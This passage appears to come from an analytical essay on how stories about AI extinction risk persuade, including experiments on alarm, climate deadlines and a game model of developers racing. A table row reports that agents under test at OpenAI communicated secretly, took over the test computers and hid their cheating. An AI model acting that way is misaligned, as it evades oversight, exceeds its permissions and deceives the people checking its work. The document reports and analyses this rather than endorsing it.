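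Fisher and Severini trace the strong version to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 he argued that people could be surer of a technological "singularity" than of the process that would lead to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later forecast that humans and machines would merge in the 2040s, based on a law of accelerating returns that he extended back to the Big Bang. People made such extrapolations before computers existed. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

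Sceptics have also trusted curves too much. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini say the two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They think science can't settle any of these questions, and they suspect that some evidence repeats the beliefs it seems to support. In 2014 Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts instead, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

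This criticism works well against Kurzweil and less well against recent forecasts. Economists have tried to measure whether the returns to AI research exceed 1, which is close to asking whether innovation outruns its bottlenecks. Their estimates are very uncertain, but they rest on about a decade of data about AI rather than on a law of cosmic history. When METR measured faster progress at Anthropic in 2026, forecasters revised their predicted dates. Nobody has comparable evidence for the strong claim that crossing the threshold is certain.

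In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and executives. To find the sources of disagreement, they paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, including arguments by people who had never met, and looked for the points where each pair first disagreed.

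Across 7,477 pairs, about 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

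These results partly support Fisher and Severini, because agreeing on what today's systems can do would not settle most of the dispute. But the dispute is about more than which story people prefer, because evidence can eventually correct a forecast or a belief about causes. The method is limited because it covers a single podcast and because the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three quarters of the conclusions. However, two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

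### Numbers without obstacles

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed work on existential risk from AI to test the expectation that academic papers rely less on drama than manifestos and podcasts do. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and got 233 results. After removing duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only in passing, they had 81 papers, each of which at least two of the three researchers read.

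Many of the papers calculate thresholds and probabilities. One proposes a minimum acceptable level of AI risk, and another speculates that systems built on language models could cut the risk from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures sound precise but describe events that nobody can calculate. Other papers describe a sudden leap in capability that leaves humanity a brief window, or *kairos*, before the point of no return.

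Almost none of the 81 papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. This omission matters most for the question of inevitability, because a process will look unstoppable if a writer leaves out everything that could slow it. Jedlička similarly complained that stories of gradual decline leave out resistance.

However, the databases exclude most reports, books and preprints, where much of the detailed work on obstacles appears. Whitfill and Wu's study of whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion came out after the search. Bareis and colleagues accept that their databases don't cover every scientific view.

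Bareis and colleagues are also too suspicious of numbers. A made-up probability can mislead, but giving none may make readers think the catastrophe is certain. An estimate of 5% implies a 95% chance that the catastrophe will not happen, which is hard to read as fatalism. Bareis and colleagues also say that the image of a closing window has psychological effects, but they inferred these from the texts and did not test any readers.

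### The charge that the danger is an ideology

El Louadi (2025) makes the strongest form of the accusation in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that the thesis of *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book works mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. El Louadi also argues that a bubble in AI investment has inflated the thesis.

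El Louadi supports this with claims about what AI had and had not done by November 2025, some of which were out of date within a year.

| Claim in November 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI progress shows no acceleration that would suggest self-improvement | Overtaken: METR found scores at Anthropic rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI |
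| AI does not automate its own advancement | Largely overtaken: AI completes 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision |
| No AI system has shown autonomous strategic awareness | Doubtful: agents that OpenAI was testing communicated secretly, took over the computers running the test and hid their cheating |
| No AI system has improved itself continuously without people | Still true on the public evidence: people direct the research at Anthropic |
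| Nobody has observed lethal misalignment that people can't fix | Still true |

The two remaining claims are important because Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on lethal misalignment. But we can infer little about systems nobody has built from the absence of lethal misalignment so far.

El Louadi's argument that AI spending is bringing diminishing returns was weak from the start. The evidence was that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2021 and 2025, while the annual gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. A pupil who improves from 70% to 86% and then to 90% may be learning as fast as ever.

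The argument about the bubble doesn't prove much either. British investors lost fortunes in the railway mania of the 1840s, and railways transformed the country anyway. Share prices reflect what investors hope to earn, so a technology can disappoint them and still be dangerous.

Even if El Louadi were right about whom the story serves, the story could still be true. Fire insurers profit from fear of fire, but the risk of fire is real. The same objection applies to a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", since calling a claim a narrative doesn't settle whether it is correct. The objection also applies to anyone who rejects a safety argument only because an AI company makes it.

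The origin of a belief matters when little else supports it. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 on catastrophe, a probability of 10%. Sound arguments double the odds, and a gripping story then triples them, raising the probability to 40%. If the reader learns that the story would have been just as gripping had it been false, they should remove its effect. The odds then fall back to 2 to 9, or about 18%, which is still above the original 10% because the arguments still count.

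### Why details persuade

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments measuring how stories can distort judgements of probability. In one, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension of relations would happen.

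The average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations alone, and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. The two figures can't both be correct, because every future with both events is also a future with the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe even though it had to be less likely.

*AI 2027* gives many reasons for the events in its story. These may lead a reader to find its race ending more likely than "AI causes human extinction by some route", which is a mistake because the race ending is one such route. Readers can avoid this by first estimating the probability that AI causes extinction by any route, then asking what share of it the story accounts for.

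A detailed story may also teach readers something. The analysts who considered only a break in relations may not have thought of Poland. Once they had, they should have raised their estimate of a break to at least their estimate for the whole story. Someone who becomes more worried after reading a scenario has therefore not necessarily been fooled.

Plausible details can also make a happy ending seem more likely, and *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending is as detailed as its race ending. In the experiment, the analysts' estimate more than tripled but was still below half a percent. This shows that plausible details can inflate a probability estimate, but it doesn't show that they make a small risk seem certain.

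Vividness may have more influence on which dangers people discuss. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one humanities scholar praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The scholar said the stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

### Whether alarm distracts or paralyses

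El Louadi and many other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people during 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

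Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. The first group saw headlines describing AI as an existential threat, the second saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third saw headlines about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in a single style so that only the content would differ.

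The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points.

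The best evidence that existential headlines distract people from present harms came from the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 10. This result was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the expected impact rose by 0.11, a change that could easily have been chance. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

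This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have limited money and staff and may have to choose which risks to address. It also doesn't show whether such headlines make people fatalistic, because Hoes and Gilardi report judgements of what AI can do, how likely this is and how much it would matter. Someone could give the highest rating to all three and still think that a treaty would prevent the disaster.

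Research on climate messages comes closer to that question, because campaigners have used deadlines for decades. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947. *Threshold, budget and deadline* points out that the clock's hands have no literal meaning. Climate deadlines do have one, because scientists calculate them by estimating how much carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a limit and dividing this budget by current emissions.

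With a carbon budget of 200 billion tonnes and emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year, for instance, the deadline is five years away. But if emissions fell steadily to zero over ten years, the total would be exactly 200 billion tonnes, which is within the budget. The deadline is the date the budget runs out if emissions stay at their current rate. A headline that gives only the date leaves out this condition and makes exceeding the budget sound inevitable.

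Whether such messages lead to action or resignation seems to depend on what else they contain. *Communicating climate change and health to specific target groups*, which summarises earlier research, reports that people are very unlikely to act unless they perceive a threat, and that emotional messages can raise concern. But after repeated exposure to frightening images, people lose interest, refuse new information or react with anger.

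Sharing an alarming message is also much easier than acting on it. In a 2024 study, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less.

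*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports more success in increasing effort. Presenting climate change as an immediate, local threat made people more willing to exert themselves, and so did challenging the habit of defending the existing social order. Making a danger feel close is not the same as making it feel terrifying, and the researchers tested deliberately alarming information separately.

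Reading about the chances of success can also change how people judge them. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, readers became less likely to believe that political leaders would respond after reading material suggesting they would not. Readers became more confident in their own ability to take part effectively after reading that people like them could do so. Most of the other predicted effects did not appear, including a rise in trust in politicians after good news about them. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that describing action as futile does harm that a frightening text need not do.

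The effect of a deadline is difficult to isolate. In one experiment in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, some participants read that destructive effects of climate change would arrive in the next few years and that "We don't have time." Others read that new research was more optimistic than earlier predictions and placed the effects further in the future. The texts differ in both hopefulness and dates, so either could explain a difference in willingness to protest.

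A cleaner test for AI would keep the danger and the date the same and vary only whether the text says people can prevent it. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* offers a model. Its 403 participants read the conclusion of an alarming climate report, and the researchers tested whether adding messages about what people can do made them more willing to act. Researchers could do the same with a passage from *The Problem*, giving one group only the prediction of extinction and another the prediction plus what it says about the off switch.

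### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

Developers and governments read these texts too, and their beliefs can change what happens. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantage of being first would drive people to build superintelligence. Fisher and Severini suggest instead that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A similar process can affect governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Governments that believe this invest heavily and make promises, which makes it harder for them to change course.

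A game between two developers illustrates how the belief could do this. Each must decide whether to race to build a dangerous system or abstain. The table shows how bad each combination of choices is for one developer. The numbers are invented, and lower is better.

| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8 | 5 |
| **Abstain** | 10 | 0 |

If the rival builds, racing is slightly less bad than being left behind. If the rival abstains, racing brings danger and expense for no good reason. Let p be the probability that the rival will build. The expected costs are

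racing: 8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p,

abstaining: 10p.

Racing is better only if 10p is greater than 5 + 3p, which means that p must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

The situation is stable whether both developers race or both abstain, because neither gains by changing course alone. If both are racing, stopping alone would raise a developer's loss from 8 to 10, and if both are abstaining, starting alone would raise it from 0 to 5. Both would much prefer that neither race, but the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

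Suppose each developer thinks the other is 60% likely to build. The expected loss is 6 from abstaining and 6.8 from racing, so both abstain. Then a widely read essay argues that nobody can stop the race, and each developer raises its estimate to 80%. The expected loss is now 8 from abstaining and 7.4 from racing, so both race. The essay was wrong about both developers when it appeared. Its claim came true because they believed it, even though the technology had not changed.

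The more rivals a developer has, the less it needs to suspect each one before it races. If it has ten rivals, and one of them building is enough to cause the losses in the first column, the developer will race once it thinks each rival is more than about 12% likely to build. It may think each one will probably hold back and still expect at least one to build.

A warning that superintelligence would kill everyone has the opposite effect, as in the earlier game between two countries. If both developers believe it and subtract 1,000 from the payoff of every outcome in which anybody builds, racing is better only if the rival is more than 99.8% likely to build. The claim that catastrophe will follow if anyone builds superintelligence is thus a strong reason to abstain, while the claim that somebody will build it regardless is a reason to race. A text that makes both claims, or that readers remember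 as making both, may therefore fail to discourage developers from building.

Belief has this effect only under some incentives. If a developer expected profits large enough to make racing alone better than mutual restraint, it would race whatever it thought of its rival, and a more hopeful essay would not change its decision. Belief also cannot change what a finished system would do, so a system with lethal goals would be dangerous however confident people were.

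Governments can change both the beliefs and the losses. Inspections that find a rival's data centres idle could bring p below 71%. A penalty of 3 for building would raise a developer's loss from building to 11 if its rival builds and 8 if its rival abstains, compared with losses of 10 and 0 from abstaining. Each developer would then do better to abstain, even if it were certain that the other would build.
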